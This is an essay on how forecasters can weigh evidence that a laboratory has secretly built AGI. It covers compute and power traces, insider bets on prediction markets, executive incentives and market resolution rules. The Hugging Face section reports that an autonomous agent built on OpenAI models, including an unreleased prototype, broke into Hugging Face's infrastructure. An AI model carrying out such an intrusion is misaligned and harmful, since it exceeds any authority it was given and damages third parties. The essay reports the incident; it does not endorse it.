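The proof supports the claim about mathematics, which isn't the same as a claim of AGI. Suppose one in ten models that could solve such problems would also be an AGI. The forecaster's probability of AGI then rises from 0.2% to 8.8%. More proofs can't raise it above 10% if a narrow theorem prover would be just as likely to produce them. To go higher, she needs a result that an AGI would be more likely to produce than a theorem prover, such as a good diagnosis of the bakery's losses.

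### Traces of a hidden project

A laboratory needs electricity, money and people to build a model, even if it keeps quiet about it. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, they use 200 megawatts, or about as much as 160,000 American homes. The laboratory can't hide that demand from the local power company, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of the building.

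From outside, a data centre that is training an AGI looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Published figures can also be unreliable. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 of Nvidia's chips, then deleted the post and wrote 100,000. And a breakthrough from a better training method might not require a bigger computer.

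Spending is an even vaguer clue. A laboratory might order a huge number of chips because of a remarkable internal result, because it expects more customers, or because it fears a rival will buy them first. It also has to order them long before they arrive, so a new data centre mostly reflects what the laboratory's executives believed a year or two earlier.

Some economists look for signs of AGI in financial markets. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things. On the first trading day after Huang declared AGI, for example, the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15% and Nvidia fell 2%. Halperin prefers real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so it takes higher rates to persuade them to. As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage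 point of growth to add about one point to real rates.

Real interest rates might indicate that investors expect AGI, but they are nearly useless for finding out whether a laboratory secretly has it, because investors can't react to a model they don't know about. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, but this may not reflect expectations of AGI, since central banks were also raising rates in those years to fight inflation.

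Hiring can be misleading too. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each to join its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta was trying to catch up after a disappointing model, but an outsider might have guessed that it had discovered something. A laboratory that had AGI might hire fewer researchers because the AGI could do some of their work, but a company running out of money also hires fewer people.

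Sudden secrecy is not reliable evidence of an AGI, because a laboratory that would lock up an AGI might also lock up a model after a security failure. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) tightened its security controls, deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, and barred its researchers from using it. Someone who knew about these measures but not the security failure behind them could easily have concluded that OpenAI had built something extraordinary. OpenAI also paused training later that summer for similar reasons.

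A single security failure explains the new controls, the locked-up model and the training pause, so multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would repeat the mistake of counting one source several times. If each ratio were 2, multiplying them would give 8, but the right answer is closer to 2.

Unexplained models on public comparison sites are more useful because outsiders can try them. On LMArena, visitors compare answers from two models without knowing which is which and vote for the better one. In August 2025, an image model called "nano-banana" became a favourite there before Google revealed it was a new version of Gemini. Companies often test ordinary products this way, so an unexplained model is good evidence that a release is coming but weak evidence of a breakthrough. Companies can also enter a version that differs from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta entered a Llama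 4 model tuned for conversation, which ranked far higher than the one people could download.

When a rival repeats a result, outsiders have better reason to believe that the first laboratory could have produced it. For example, Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within hours of OpenAI's. But a rumour can also prompt a rival to try the problem, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. If the rival succeeds, that is evidence that AI can solve the problem, but not that the rumour was accurate.

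### Who spoke first about Hugging Face

In July 2026, the public learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because of what it had done to another company.

- *16 July.* Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it.
- *21 July.* OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released.
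- *28 July.* OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.
- *26 August.* OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the weekend of the intrusion and OpenAI telling Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible. Until then, Hugging Face had to guess. In its disclosure, it suggested the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open model that never had any. ETV Bharat reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack was so sophisticated that it appeared to have come from a frontier laboratory.

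Delangue was right, so a victim can sometimes recognise a frontier laboratory's work without the laboratory's help. But neither explanation in his company's disclosure involved an unreleased prototype, and he had no public way to tell whose prototype it was. If OpenAI had said nothing, outsiders would have had good evidence that the attacker was very capable, but almost none about which laboratory had built it.

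### Bets by people who know

Prediction markets let people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of about 12%. An employee who knows that a laboratory will announce something next week can make money by betting on it, and everyone else can watch the price move. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that the two biggest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a useful signal.

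OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of WIRED's report. The data firm Unusual Whales told WIRED that it had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, all around OpenAI events. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Two days after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, another new account bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again.

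These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that the traders were insiders. An enthusiast who correctly read OpenAI's public hints might also have opened a new account that week. Unusual Whales also analysed the bets already knowing how each event had turned out. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster would need to know how often groups of new accounts bet just as heavily on launches that never happened.

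Other researchers have looked for insiders across a whole platform. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on unlikely outcomes and classed 556 of them, about 4.5%, as potential insiders. It warned that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, armies and intelligence agencies can too. A rival laboratory could do the same with bets about AI.

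Anyone with some money can also fake this kind of evidence. The data site Struct listed a Polymarket question about GPT-6's release with 202 traders and $3,316 in liquidity, the money available to trade against. In a market that small, one person could spend less than a good laptop costs and move the price a long way.

Prosecutions may make genuine insider bets rarer. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Those bets were about search trends, which Google can measure exactly. Insiders can know a launch date just as precisely, but they may disagree about whether their own model is an AGI, so a surge of informed bets on an AGI announcement would mainly show that an announcement was scheduled.

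### Ranking the evidence

The table starts with the evidence that should change a forecaster's mind most. The order is a judgement, and a detailed leak can be stronger evidence than a sloppy test.

| Evidence | Claim it mainly supports | How easily someone could fake it | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trial on unseen work from many occupations | Existence and generality | Hard, if the evaluator controls the test | Months after the laboratory agrees |
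| Evaluator's review of original logs, with a rerun | Existence and provenance | Hard, unless the laboratory withholds records | Weeks or months after it agrees |
| Published proof with Lean files | Correctness, and existence to a lesser degree | Correctness: very hard. Authorship: easy | As soon as the laboratory publishes |
| Leaked document or named insider describing a specific test | Existence | Moderately hard | Often before any announcement |
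| A rival's independent repetition | Correctness, and that such a model is possible | Hard | Hours to months later |
| Unexplained model on a comparison site | Existence | Hard to fake ability, easy to enter a special version | Usually weeks before release |
| Anonymous report | Existence | Easy | At any time |
| Insiders' bets | That an announcement is coming | Easy in a small market | Hours or days before the announcement |
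| Computing, power use and spending | That a large project exists | Expensive | Months or years ahead |
| Hiring, secrecy or paused training | Existence, very weakly | Easy | At any time |
| Another story from the same source | Almost nothing new | Very easy | Within hours |

The earliest evidence is mostly weak. In the first week after a rumour, a forecaster will usually have little more than anonymous reports and a few indirect clues, so she shouldn't change her prior estimate much unless the laboratory publishes something she can check.

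### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Laboratories have a lot to gain from looking close to AGI. In October 2026, Anthropic published its filing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). If a rumour of a breakthrough raised that value by 1%, shareholders would gain $15 billion to $20 billion. A company raising private funding has a similar motive. Talented researchers also want to work at the leading laboratory, and may accept more of their pay in shares if they expect the price to rise sharply.

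Suppliers also gain from claiming AGI. In March 2026, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang counted a company that reached that value only briefly, because Fridman "didn't say forever". Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He declared AGI again in September without mentioning the billion-dollar test.

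By Fortune's count, Huang had declared AGI twice before September. He may believe it each time, but because he also says it when most researchers disagree, his declarations are almost no evidence that AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that on the day of his September post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The two statements are compatible, but Huang's also promotes chip sales.

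A forecaster can allow for incentives when she chooses the likelihood ratio. Suppose a chief executive who had AGI would hint at it 80% of the time, and one who merely hoped to build it would hint at it 50% of the time. The ratio is then 1.6, so a hint raises her probability that the executive has AGI from 2% to only 3.2%. She should assign a higher ratio to an admission that costs the speaker money, because fewer people would make it falsely.

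But a laboratory that really has AGI also has strong reasons to keep quiet, besides the risks of theft and of a race with its rivals. Regulators might demand tests or a pause, and customers might put off buying the current model to wait for the new one.

Silence is therefore fairly weak evidence against AGI, especially in the first few months. A laboratory can also exaggerate and conceal at the same time, by hinting at an astonishing result in interviews while refusing to release details. Outsiders would hear much the same from a laboratory that had no such result.

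### How forecasting platforms settle the question

People don't agree on what counts as AGI, so forecasting platforms usually ask whether a company will announce it. The wallet provider Solflare carries copies of two Kalshi questions. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves to yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline, and Kalshi checks this with OpenAI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has stricter wording and requires a company to announce officially and explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count.

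Polymarket has run markets on similar questions for years. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* preserves the rules of an early one, in which people traded $907,000. An announcement by OpenAI or an official representative would settle the market, and Polymarket would also consider a consensus of credible reporting.

| Question | Platform | Price in spring or early summer 2026 |
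|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 12% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi | 15% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | Kalshi | 26% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2029 | Kalshi | 64% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | Kalshi | 73% |

The exact wording of a market's rules matters when an executive hedges. When reporters asked Greg Brockman in September whether Astra could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model". He is an official representative of OpenAI, but "might" falls well short of the explicit announcement Kalshi requires. A 2025 question, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, counted statements from key executives as well as press releases. Under that wording, traders could have argued at length over whether Brockman's remarks counted, since he also told reporters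 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists the Polymarket question as relying on several sources, with no rule for choosing between them. Disputes go to a system called UMA. On UMA, somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless another person challenges it. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital tokens can vote. These voters can compare press reports, but they can't test the model any better than other outsiders can.

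The prices are also easy to misread as the probability of AGI. The chance of an announcement is

*P*(announcement) = *P*(AGI) × *P*(announcement if AGI) + *P*(no AGI) × *P*(announcement if no AGI)

Two traders could pay about the same price for a bet that OpenAI will announce AGI by the deadline while disagreeing by a factor of four about whether it will have AGI. Suppose one trader thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by then. She thinks there is a 60% chance it would announce AGI if it had it, and a 10% chance it would announce AGI if it didn't. Her chance of an announcement is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12.5%, which is close to Polymarket's price. The other trader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI, a 60% chance that OpenAI would announce it, and no chance of a false announcement, so his chance of an announcement is 12%.

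After an announcement, Polymarket would pay both of them in full, but he would be certain that OpenAI had AGI, while she would put the probability at 0.03/0.125, or 24%.

Private evidence makes this worse. Kalshi's rules for the question about any company bar people with material non-public information from trading, so the employees who know most about an unreleased model can't legitimately correct the price. If a laboratory used an AGI internally throughout 2030 but didn't announce it until 2032, everyone who had bet on an announcement before 2031 would lose, including those who had correctly predicted the AGI.

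A leak might not be enough for a prediction market to resolve to yes. If a newspaper reported that a laboratory had AGI and the laboratory declined to comment, the market would still resolve to no under Kalshi's explicit-announcement rule. Under Polymarket's older wording, traders could argue about the consensus of credible reporting, but the reports would need to say that the company had announced AGI, not just that it had built it. Private access doesn't count for ordinary releases either. In the GPT-6 question, a closed beta was not enough, however many people had used the model.

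Question writers could ask about evidence instead, such as whether a named evaluator will report by 30 June that an unreleased model matched professionals on at least half of 500 unseen jobs. Forecasters would learn much more from a yes than from a press release, but a no might mean only that the laboratory had denied the evaluator access.
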